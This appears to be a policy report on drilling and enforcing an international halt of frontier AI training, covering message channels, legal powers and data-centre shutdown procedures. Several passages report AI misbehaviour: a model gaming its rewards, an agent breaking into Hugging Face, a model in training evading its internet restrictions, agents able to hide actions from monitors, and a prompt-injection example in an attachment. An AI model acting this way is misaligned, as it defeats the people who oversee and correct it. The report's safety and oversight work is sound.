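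The September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A military line could carry a halt order as a backup, but it might also make the order look like part of a military confrontation. Officials should therefore discuss using the line this way in advance.

### A drill in three messages

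A notification test could begin as soon as two governments have named their desks. The design below adapts ordinary emergency practice and is untried.

The opening message is a plain test, sent at an unannounced time within a period of several weeks that governments would agree on beforehand. Only exercise control, the team running the script, would know the time, and it should choose an inconvenient one, such as a public holiday or the middle of the night. Even this much surprise could alarm a rival government, so the first round should have a published time.

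The next message contains a fault. An easy one is an end time earlier than the start time, which software should catch. A harder one is an order to stop "all large training runs" with no figure for "large". In either case, the recipient should ask the sender what was meant, and the drill should count a prompt query as a success. The worst response is for an officer to guess the intended meaning, correct the message and pass it on as fact.

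For the last message, exercise control declares the main channel out of use and sends the order by the backup route. This tests whether the backup works and whether the desk staff will trust it. An impostor might well claim that the usual system had failed, so exercise control should sometimes send a version with an invalid signature. Staff fail the test equally if they accept both versions or reject both.

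Observers at every desk would keep a log on synchronised clocks.

| Hop | What observers record |
|---|---|
| Decision to sending desk | When leaders approved the text, when it left and who signed |
| Sending desk to foreign duty desk | Route, arrival time and any change in the text |
| Checks at the duty desk | Which checks staff made, how long each took and which they skipped |
| Duty desk to responsible official | Number of attempts, time until the official read the order and the version he or she saw |
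| Official back to sender | Wording of the read-back, including every mistake |
| Sender's response | Time taken to notice a mistake or a missing reply, and what the sender did |

Organisers should check the order's wording as carefully as its delivery time. Duty officers summarise, translators choose between near-synonyms, and an assistant may read only the first lines over the telephone. Organisers should compare the last version with the original and find the step where each difference arose. A total time of two hours would not show whether the delay came from a bad line or from an officer who was afraid to wake a minister.

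### When a drill passes for the real thing

Every test creates a small risk that somebody will believe it. Two American false alarms show how that can happen.

On 9 November 1979, shortly before 11 a.m. Eastern time, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon, its alternate command post and the headquarters of the strategic bombers and missiles. Senior officers held an emergency conference, missile crews received a warning, and fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and judged the alarm false within about six minutes.

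Investigators traced the false alarm to a test scenario that had got into the computers running the live warning system. The simulated attack looked real on the displays. Five days after the alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter about the danger of such errors. NORAD later moved this kind of testing to a separate site.

The Hawaii alarm began with an unannounced drill at the state's emergency management agency. At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during the change of shift, a night-shift supervisor pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command and played a recorded message over the phone to the incoming staff. The message opened and closed with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but in between it included the sentence "This is not a drill."

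One officer later said he had heard "This is not a drill" but missed the word "exercise". At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu, clicked to confirm, and sent phones across Hawaii a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, and by 8:10 it had told Pacific Command and the Honolulu police. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but sent no correction to people who had already received it. It posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The correction reached phones only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert, partly because nobody had prepared a message for a false alarm. The Federal Communications Commission's investigation also found that the software showed the same confirmation question for tests and live alerts.

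A mistaken halt order would do less immediate harm than either alarm could have. Companies could resume from their checkpoints after losing some hours of expensive computing. But if only one country stopped, it might suspect that its rival had tricked it, and companies would have reason to doubt the next order.

Fear of mistaking an exercise for a real event can also lead people to mistake a real event for an exercise. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers told air defence staff about a hijacked airliner, the staff asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" They had a large exercise under way that week. They got an answer in seconds, but only because the person asking was already on the phone with the person who knew.

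### Four safeguards

Marking drill messages comes first, and Hawaii shows that labelling only the start and end of a message is not enough. Every message in a drill, including replies and forwarded extracts, should carry the exercise label in every field, and no script should say that it is real. An officer who hears only ten seconds from the middle should still be able to tell that it is a drill.

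A drill label can get lost, so drill messages should also be technically separate from real ones. Exercise control would sign its messages with special keys that live systems reject and that expire when the drill ends. An order signed with such a key could not pass as genuine even if someone removed every label. A drill with special keys does not test the real ones, but a government could test those with a separate line check, a message signed with the real key that contains no order, only a request for a numbered reply.

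NORAD's officers could check their screens against satellites and radars. People who receive a halt order have no similar instrument, so they have to verify the order by calling back. Whoever answers must always say truthfully whether the message is part of an exercise, even if that spoils the test. Exercise control should staff the call-back number throughout the drill.

Exercise control needs a stop word that ends the drill everywhere at once, with a correction already written and translated. Anyone who learned the word might try to use it to cancel a real halt, so desks should obey it only when it is signed with an exercise key, and it should have no effect on messages signed with the real key. Any real emergency message during a drill should end the drill automatically. Otherwise, someone who wanted others to ignore a real order would do best to send it on the day of an exercise.

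### When software reads the message first

Many offices could soon use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to sort, translate and forward official mail. We know of no published test of agents handling a halt order, so we reason here from how such systems work.

AI agents would help catch some routine errors, because they could check an order at any hour and spot an impossible date or a missing threshold in seconds. But an agent that condenses a page to three lines might leave out the word "exercise", which would repeat Hawaii's mistake. If another agent then passed the summary to a dozen ministries and data centres, the error could spread before anybody had read the original. Agents can also mistake text inside a document for an instruction to themselves, so an attacker could hide a line in an attachment telling the agent to mark the order as a drill and file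 it.

Read-back would lose most of its value if an AI agent answered for the recipient, because the agent could repeat the order perfectly while every responsible official was asleep. Voice calls also offer less protection than they once did, since software can imitate a known official, so calling a number from the recipient's own list matters more than recognising the voice. There is also a conflict of interest if the agent runs on a model from a company that the order would stop, or if the halt was triggered by an AI system that has already entered official networks.

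A sensible rule would let AI agents sort and translate messages but forbid them to acknowledge an order, change its status or forward it without the complete signed original. A named person would have to read that original and give the read-back. The understanding Bessent described would not require this, because it concerns military decisions and a halt order would probably pass through civilian offices. The drill can test the rule with little effort by sending the faulty message to one desk that uses agents and one that does not, then recording which desk notices the fault and whether a person was awake when the reply was sent.

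## Can each government turn the order into a binding domestic command?

A halt order binds governments at most, even after every duty officer has confirmed it, while companies answer to domestic law. In Britain, a treaty does not change anyone's legal duties until Parliament legislates. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the country under international law but have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out. An emergency change of threshold under the MIRI draft would therefore probably bind companies only through their own governments, and the same is certainly true of a joint order that is not based on a treaty.

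*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes legal force as one of three parts of such a regime, alongside technical controls on chips and tracking of who owns them. Its main legal tools are limits on producing, exporting and licensing chips, which would do little about a training run already under way. To stop that run, somebody has to order a named company to halt it.

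### From a message to a command

Six things have to happen before a company is under a legal duty to stop.

1. Lawyers find a law that lets somebody give the order.
2. Officials establish the facts that this law requires, such as an imminent danger.
3. The person with the authority signs.
4. The government delivers the order to the right legal entity, which lawyers call service.
5. A penalty makes disobedience cost more than obedience.
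6. The company gets a chance to appeal, and a court may suspend the order while it decides.

The American government took several of these steps in June 2026, for a different purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, used export controls to require a licence for any foreign person to use either model, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the problem but immediately took both models down for all users, as Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026)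 reported. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June.

So the US government can give orders to a named company, and at least one company complied before disputing the order. But the order concerned access to finished models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it stopped Anthropic from training other models.

### What American officials could use today

No American statute appears to expressly authorize an official to stop a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use it to stop an American company from renting chips to a foreign customer, but it is a weak legal basis for stopping that company from training its own model on its own chips in the United States.

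The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might try to allocate data centres to other work, but Congress wrote the law mainly to make companies produce things, and using it to make them stop would be new. Most of its powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, so a government lawyer would first have to check that they were still in force. Export controls might let the Commerce Department bar foreign engineers from accessing an unfinished model. At a company with many foreign staff, that could severely disrupt a training run, but it would not legally require the company to stop.

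Much of current US practice relies on requests. Associated Press reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the administration's request, and that a presidential order on vetting models before release describes companies' participation as voluntary. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary, and it covers internal controls and outside auditors but gives nobody the power to stop training. In a real crisis, companies might well agree to stop if the president asked, and a request is quicker than an order. But a company could legally refuse, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on a voluntary promise to stop.

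California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law expressly authorizes state officials to halt a training run.

### The bills in Congress

*The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, comes closest. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual warning if the danger left no time for it. The order would take effect when served, and would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the company carry on, which could include a compute provider. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation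 per day. The largest developers might be able to afford that, so the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations may matter more.

A provisional order would last no more than 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time.

This would be a strong power over a single dangerous model, but it fits a coordinated halt badly. Each order names one developer and requires a finding that the models it covers are dangerous. A coordinated halt would stop runs because of their size, including runs that nobody considers dangerous. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the halt agreed with other states still had weeks to run. If the bill passed, section 8 would become the only lawful way for any federal official,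 including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of such a risk, so officials could no longer use the older emergency laws for that purpose.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. The bill lists stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down. It does not list halting training, but the list is not exhaustive, and a lawyer could argue for including it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime.

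The bill's bigger weakness is that it would probably not cover a model still in training, because it applies only to companies that offer a system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes a similar problem with the incident that prompted the bill, a July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. The break-in began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes both structured tests and systems that nobody outside the company can use.

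Neither bill had passed the House by late November. Ted Lieu, who sponsors the Kill Switch bill, wants it passed before this Congress ends. The Frontier Act's sponsors have described a revised version but have not published its text. In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in September, but Rand Paul's objection blocked the attempt, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a permanent ban on superintelligent AI that month, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. Their ban would outlaw a type of system rather than give an official the power to order a temporary stop.

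### The EU, Britain and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

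These powers probably don't reach a model that is still in training and has never been on the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. However, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can happen before training ends. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. The Commission may therefore learn of a run early and ask how the company is managing the risks. A lawyer could argue that reducing the risks of a model already on the market includes pausing work on its next version, but there is no clear power to order such a pause. Member states remain responsible for national security, so a French or German order would need its own basis in national law.

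Britain has a broad emergency power but no AI statute like the EU's. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations that can prohibit almost any activity. They must be satisfied that an emergency has happened or is about to, that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak. The emergency must threaten serious damage of a listed kind, such as loss of life or disruption of energy supplies. That test would be easy to meet if rogue AI agents were already attacking power stations, but much harder if the danger was a forecast about what a half-trained model might do. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them, and the maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. No government seems to have used the power yet.

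China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, gives governments wide powers to close sites and stop activities during disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public security. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research and development that the public cannot use. Neither expressly mentions training runs. This omission probably matters less than it would elsewhere, because Chinese officials can pressure a company through licences, state-owned data centres and direct instructions. China may be able to act quickly this way, but American officials could not inspect an unwritten instruction, so a drill should test whether China would issue its command in writing and show it to the other participants.

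| Jurisdiction | Nearest existing power | Does it reach a model in training? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls and emergency economic powers | Indirectly at best |
| European Union | Commission measures under the AI Act | Probably not before the model goes on the market |
| Britain | Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act | Possibly, if ministers can show a listed emergency |
| China | Emergency law and direct instructions | No express power, though officials could probably do it |

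### A legal drill in four parts

In a legal drill, officials have to produce the order, not just discuss it. The design below is untried, and a country could run it alone.

Government lawyers start by drafting the order in advance, leaving blanks for whatever they can't know yet. Filling in those blanks is itself a test. The Frontier Act, for instance, would require an order to identify the model it covers, and an unfinished model may have only an internal code name that no official has heard. The lawyers also need the company's exact legal name, the affiliates that own its data centres and an address where somebody will accept documents at any hour.

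The next step is a timed legal opinion. Two teams of government lawyers, working separately, receive the same scenario and have six hours to write down which power applies, who may sign and which facts must be true. Because they must sign the opinion, they have to choose a power and can't just say that one is "probably" available, as they could in a discussion. If two competent teams choose different laws, a company's lawyers will exploit the disagreement.

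The organisers then take a void copy and the supporting file to the official who would have to sign a real order. The official must sign, refuse or write down what is missing. Someone who agreed to a halt in a seminar may hesitate to sign a statement that a particular model threatens catastrophe. The test also shows whether a deputy can sign when the minister is travelling, and whether the office requires a handwritten signature. Every page should be marked void and name a fictional company, because a leaked order against a real one could move its share price.

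The last part is a mock hearing where lawyers playing the company ask a retired judge to suspend the order. The government has to decide what evidence it can disclose. The Frontier Act would give the company a hearing inside the Commerce Department and access to all the information the Secretary relied on, so the government might have to choose between protecting an ally's intelligence and defending its order. Ordinary courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional, so the mock hearing should include such a claim.

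The exercise should also give other parties a turn. Heatmap's *Trump's Executive Order Banning Wind Ruled Illegal* reported that in December 2025 a federal judge struck down President Trump's order halting permits for wind energy, more than ten months after he signed it. The plaintiffs were states that stood to lose tax revenue, and a state with many data centres could make a similar claim against a halt. Courts can also disagree with each other. Anthropic brought two cases against the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and News Anyway reported that an appeals court refused to suspend the label while another federal judge suspended it.

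### The same order in two countries

Suppose the same mock order reaches two invented countries at 18:00 on a Friday. It halts all training runs above 10^25 FLOP for 30 days, starting in 48 hours. The trigger is a dangerous result in one company's unfinished model. Each country has three companies with runs above the limit. Country A has a standing power modelled on the Frontier Act, and Country B has no such power. The times below are made up, and a drill would replace them with real ones.

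| Hours after arrival | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lawyers open the prepared order and confirm the power | Lawyers find no law that fits |
| 8 | The minister signs an order against the company whose model caused the alarm | Ministers write to all three companies, asking them to stop |
| 20 | Lawyers advise against signing for the other two, whose models have shown no danger | One company agrees, one will stop only if its rivals do, and one refuses |
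| 30 | The minister asks for evidence against the two remaining models, and there is none | Drafters finish a short bill |
| 48 | One company of three is under orders | One company of three has promised to stop, and parliament can't sit until Tuesday |

Country A stalls on the finding of fact that its order requires, while Country B stalls because it has no legal basis for an order. A foreign government counting companies on Sunday evening would see much the same result in both. A review on paper could easily miss Country A's problem, because its lawyers could truthfully report that the government had the power to stop training. The remedy is to let Country A also issue an order on the ground that other states have agreed to halt on the same terms. Country B needs either a standing law or a bill that party leaders have read and broadly accepted before the crisis.

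A legislature can pass a law quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed a law in one day that let ministers direct steel companies to keep their furnaces running. But the government had a large majority and the factory was popular. WLRN noted in mid-September that the US House had one week left to act before a break until after the November elections. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), the AI companies' crisis planners doubt that Democrats would manage to shut AI down quickly, partly because the economy now depends heavily on AI spending.

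### Would ready-made orders invite abuse?

A president who wanted to punish a company or help its competitor could misuse an order that needs only a name and a signature. Emergency powers are already suspected of being used on false pretexts. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined a lawsuit against Trump's declaration of an energy emergency, which speeds up fossil-fuel projects by cutting short environmental reviews. Weiser called the situation a "made-up emergency", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado joins lawsuit against Trump energy emergency order* (2026). An AI emergency would be even easier to invent, since most of the evidence would be technical and secret. Companies might also hesitate to report alarming results if a report could trigger a prepared order against them.

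Defenders of standing powers reply that a government without a lawful procedure will improvise one, with fewer limits. They point to expiry dates, confirmation by the legislature and publication as safeguards. This argument holds only if the law contains those safeguards, and the American bills vary in which ones they include. The Kill Switch bill sets no expiry date for an order. The Frontier Act sets one but would require publication only of final orders, so a provisional order could run for 45 days without the public being told, though Congress would be informed.

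Expiry dates are also a weak safeguard when renewal is easy. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A drill can test for this habit by jumping ahead to the day the order lapses and giving officials a renewal file in which the original evidence no longer holds up. If they renew anyway, the safeguard has failed. To test confirmation by the legislature, organisers can ask its clerks how soon members could meet and vote, then give a few real members the file and see what they ask for. Publication is the easiest to check. Officials redact the mock order as they would a real one, and an outside lawyer who has seen nothing else tries to work out from it who has to stop, why and until when.

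The organisers should also include an improper order without warning participants, such as one that cites no evidence about a company's model and names the company just after its chief executive has criticised the government. They would record who objects, how far the order gets and whether anyone writes the objection down. A refusal would be only mildly reassuring, because civil servants risk nothing by refusing an order with no legal force. If the order went through unquestioned, critics of standing powers would have a strong case for keeping such powers out of the law.

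## Can data centres and AI companies actually stop their training runs?

An AI company can stop a training run on its own computers in minutes, and the largest runs stop and restart often. Meta counted 466 interruptions, most of them unplanned, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. But there is no public record of a company stopping a run on a government's orders, with a deadline and limits set by someone else. The closest evidence is from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training, showing that companies can hold back very expensive work for weeks. During one of these pauses, however, an automatic stop failed and staff took two and a half hours to end a single run by hand.

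### How an operator stops a run

Large data centres use a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs. It lists who owns each job, how many chips the job has and when it started, but usually not how many FLOP the job has used. Staff have to estimate that from the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reached. A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes just under three days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed, and almost four at 30 per cent. Two honest engineers could therefore disagree for a day about whether a run has crossed the limit. Staff also have to add up the run's earlier jobs, because each restart may appear in the records as a new one.

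Next, the operator saves a checkpoint. To resume smoothly, the software needs the weights, its place in the training data and several running averages for every weight. These averages make a resumable checkpoint several times larger than the finished model. Thousands of machines save their pieces at the same time, usually within minutes. One missing piece can make the copy unusable, so staff should check the copy before they end the job.

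To end the job, the scheduler tells every process to exit, waits for a set time and then kills any that remain. Because breakdowns are common, many training systems relaunch a dead job automatically. Unless someone turns this feature off, the run may restart a few minutes later.

The scheduler will also give the idle chips to the next job in the queue, which could be another run that the halt covers. The operator has to block covered jobs while allowing inference and small jobs, and watch for small jobs that together make up one large run.

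Many systems delete old logs automatically, so the operator must suspend deletion too. Staff can also record the checkpoint's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the halt ends, a matching hash shows that the run resumed from the saved copy, though it can't rule out that somebody trained a second copy elsewhere. Engineers then reload the checkpoint and confirm that the model's error rate continues from where it left off. Reloading and checking can take hours if the software or the number of chips changed during the halt.

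### Rented chips and blurred jobs

Many companies train on rented machines. The compute provider can see how many chips a customer has, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. It usually can't see the customer's code or data, because contracts and encryption keep them private.

Power use and network traffic give a cloud provider clues about which jobs are training runs. In a large run, thousands of chips exchange results at the same time and their power use tends to rise and fall together, while demand for inference follows users' daily activity. But a customer could disguise a run with dummy work, or split it between providers so that each sees a job below the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose know-your-customer checks for large cloud rentals, covering the customer's identity, purpose and pattern of use. With those checks, a provider would know whom to contact,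 but it would still rely on the customer to say which jobs the halt order covers. A provider that didn't trust the answer could only cut off all of the customer's chips, including those doing inference that the halt was meant to spare.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the scope of a halt order even harder to define. In RL, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can use more computing power than adjusting the weights. It may also run on separate chips, where it looks much like a chatbot answering customers.

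If the order covers only changes to the weights, a company could spend the halt producing and scoring attempts, then train on them when it ends. Extending the order to all inference by an unfinished model would also stop the safety tests that might show whether the halt is still needed. Drafters could cover attempts that anyone will later use for training and allow evaluations up to a fixed computing budget. That wording is untried, and it would depend on companies keeping honest records of which attempts were for training and which were for evaluation.

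OpenAI had to draw a similar line in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models' inference in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. A halt could do the same, stopping every large job at once and releasing the exempt ones afterwards. This would interrupt some harmless work, but engineers wouldn't have to settle every borderline case before the deadline.

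### The tools and their grades

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper by three MIRI researchers, rates the readiness of tools for a halt. A tool is rated high if it faces no technological hurdles, medium if implementing it would take significant effort, and low if it has no working prototype or important parts of it are undefined. Controls at the data centre are rated high, including switches that disable chips, limits on the connections between chips, and outside measurements that help to classify the chips' work. Mechanisms built into the chips are rated low, as is software that monitors or restricts jobs, which may be easier to subvert, according to the paper.

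The grades are preliminary estimates of the technology only. A high grade doesn't mean that anyone has installed the switch, has the right to use it or has practised using it. The paper gives only a medium grade to identifying which data centres need monitoring, which matters because an operator can't switch off a site that nobody has listed.

Al Ramiah and colleagues call their whole scheme the "Compute Pause Button". Several of its technical parts would act on the chips themselves.

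| Tool | How it would stop a run | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls at the data centre | Staff disable chips or their connections | High, according to Barnett and colleagues | Needs access to the building or its operator's help |
| Software monitoring | A program checks jobs and blocks forbidden ones | Low, according to Barnett and colleagues | Operators may be able to subvert it |
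| Offline licensing | Chips stop when their computing allowance runs out | Within a year using firmware, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues | Forged licences and altered firmware |
| Fixed sets | Chips can't connect to enough others for a large run | Under a year, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues | Newer training methods need far less bandwidth |
| Tamper-proof FLOP caps | A sealed processor counts operations and halts the chip | Several years away, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues | Users could split a run into smaller ones |

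Offline licensing is the closest mechanism to a pause button. Each licence lets a chip perform a limited number of operations, so a regulator could pause training by refusing to renew it. The paper cites Intel's "On Demand" scheme, which activates processor features remotely, as a precedent. The optimistic timetable seems to conflict with the low grade that Barnett and colleagues give to chip-based mechanisms. This is probably because the quick version relies on firmware, the software stored on the chip, which a skilled owner could alter. The two papers are also not fully independent, because Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier MIRI work.

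Licensing would also stop runs slowly. If each licence covered a week of full-speed work, chips would keep training for up to a week after the regulator stopped renewing, and for three and a half days on average. Hourly licences would stop runs faster, but a breakdown at the licensing office could then stop every chip within the hour. Because a simple count of operations can't separate training from inference, the chips would stop both when their licences ran out.

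Chip-level tools have made little visible progress since those papers appeared, and the main supplier, Nvidia, opposes one of them, the kill switch. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned it about alleged back doors in its chips, Nvidia said publicly that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Any government that depends on foreign chips has reason to agree.

Monitoring software has advanced more, at least inside the companies. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires it in all RL training and evaluations that involve tools. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

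However, these monitors are designed to detect misbehaving models and would not show an operator whether a job exceeds a treaty limit. They also have gaps. In October, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For a government trying to enforce a halt, the low grade for software still seems about right.

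### What the companies paused in 2026

Each of the three pauses stopped part of a company's work.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Apparently, lower-risk environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
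| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | By implication, work on weaker models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

During its first pause, OpenAI "did not halt all research", according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The company described its largest RL run in August as "planned" and on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that staff had "restarted" it on 28 August. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI interrupted a run in progress or delayed one that had barely begun. Delaying a start is much easier than interrupting a run, and it would provide little evidence about the steps that a halt requires.

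Anthropic's pause applied to RL environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring them. A company can remove the risky environments while its chips keep training on the rest, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does not say how many chips, if any, stood idle. The same post has better evidence that a large run can resume from an earlier point. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the problem, changed the environments and resumed training.

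OpenAI paused training in September after an automatic stop failed. On 20 September, a month after the company published its 30-minute rule, a model in training got around its internet restrictions, and the monitoring system raised its highest alert. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05, three minutes after the system raised it, but the automatic stop didn't work and staff didn't end the run by hand until 12:34. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that the failure caused confusion over whether staff should have stopped the run at all.

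The detection, the alert and the reviewer's response took minutes, and almost all the delay came from the decision and the manual stop. Any fix is difficult, according to Infobae, because an automatic stop will also act on false alarms, while one that needs a person's approval has to wait for that person. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training. An exercise should include an automatic stop that fails, because staff who rely on it may have no plan for that.

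Outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for all this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the US government that it would delay its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account names an outside body that confirmed the runs had stopped. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, but The Straits Times reported that they hadn't verified the repairs. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, but it was to cover the security incidents, not the pause.

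It is also easier for a company to pause by choice than under an outside order. OpenAI knew what jobs it was running, decided which ones mattered, wrote its own exceptions and set the date for resuming. Its engineers had just seen a model do something alarming. Under a halt order, a company might have to stop a run that its staff considered safe, because of a result at a competitor, with no say over when it could restart. Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, too. Axios noted that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause if a model's abilities outpaced the company's control over them.

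### Four rehearsals, from paper to several providers

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers write clear emergency escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The sequence below applies that advice to a training halt. It is untried, and each rehearsal should start only after staff have fixed the faults found in the previous one.

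A paper walk-through needs only a mock order and a real job list from a past date, with customers' names removed. Engineers from the AI company and its compute provider separately mark each job as covered, exempt or unclear, then compare their answers. The list should include hard cases, such as an RL job whose rollouts run in another building, or a run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP that will cross the limit the next day. If the two teams disagree about many jobs, the order's wording needs work before anyone tests it on real machines.

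Staff can stop a small model's training run on a test cluster of a few hundred chips, under a scaled-down limit. Exercise control should plant ordinary faults, such as an automatic restart left on, a full disk that spoils the checkpoint, and a second covered job waiting in the queue. Observers record the time from the stop order to the last change in the weights, whether inference kept working, and whether the resumed run behaved normally. They should keep watching for at least an hour after the stop, because a relaunched job will show up only then.

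The next exercise is to pause one real run for an hour. The first attempt could follow a scheduled checkpoint, with senior engineers present and a rule that lets exercise control cancel if anything looks wrong. A later attempt should happen during the night shift, without telling the staff when. Keeping the chips idle for the full hour is important because engineers normally restart a run as fast as they can after a breakdown, so they have little practice at leaving expensive chips unused while colleagues ask for them.

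The most realistic version of the exercise stops runs at several providers at once, preferably in more than one country. It would show whether the providers interpret the same order in the same way, and whether a customer who loses chips at one provider moves its run to another that isn't taking part.

Stopping many sites at once could also destabilise the power grid. A site with 100,000 H100s draws very roughly 150 megawatts. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused data centres to switch automatically to backup power. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, and grid operators had to keep voltage from rising too far. Ten sites of that size stopping in the same second could have a similar effect. Organisers should warn grid operators and have the sites reduce power in stages, and a real halt order should allow time for the same steps.

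### What a live pause would cost

We assume a training run on 100,000 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each. The chip count is realistic, since OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The price is an assumption, and newer chips may cost more.

Idle chips then cost $250,000 an hour. If the run saves a checkpoint every half hour, an abrupt stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, worth $62,500, and at most 30 minutes, worth $125,000. If engineers need half an hour to get the run back to full speed, that adds another $125,000. An abrupt one-hour pause therefore costs about $437,500 on average. Saving a checkpoint just before the stop would reduce that to roughly $375,000.

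A run of that size lasting 90 days would cost $540 million in chip time, so the drill would add less than a tenth of one per cent. These figures exclude staff time, the value of releasing a model earlier and the risk that the run fails to resume properly. A failed restart would probably worry a company most, though a run that already recovers from several breakdowns a day should also recover from a planned stop.

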